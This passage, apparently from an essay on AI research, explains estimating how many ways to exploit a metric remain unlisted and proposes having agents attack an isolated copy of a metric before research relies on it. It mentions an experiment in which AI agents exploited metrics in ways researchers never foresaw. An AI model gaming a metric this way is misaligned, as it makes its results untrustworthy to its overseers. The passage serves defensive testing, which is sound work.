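Researchers can roughly estimate how many exploits a list is missing with a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The ecologists catch some fish, mark them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose two teams separately list the ways to exploit a metric. One finds 20, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30, and the combined list has 25, so about five are missing. The true number is probably higher, because exploits that are hard for one team to imagine are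 likely to be hard for the other. The researchers in the April experiment, for instance, foresaw none of their agents' exploits.

A laboratory can rely less on human foresight by asking agents to break an isolated copy of a metric before any research depends on it. This would test the metric on solutions that people have never proposed, which years of ordinary use can't do. If the agents fail, that is evidence only about that metric and those agents, so the laboratory would have to repeat the test whenever it gave the metric to a more capable model.
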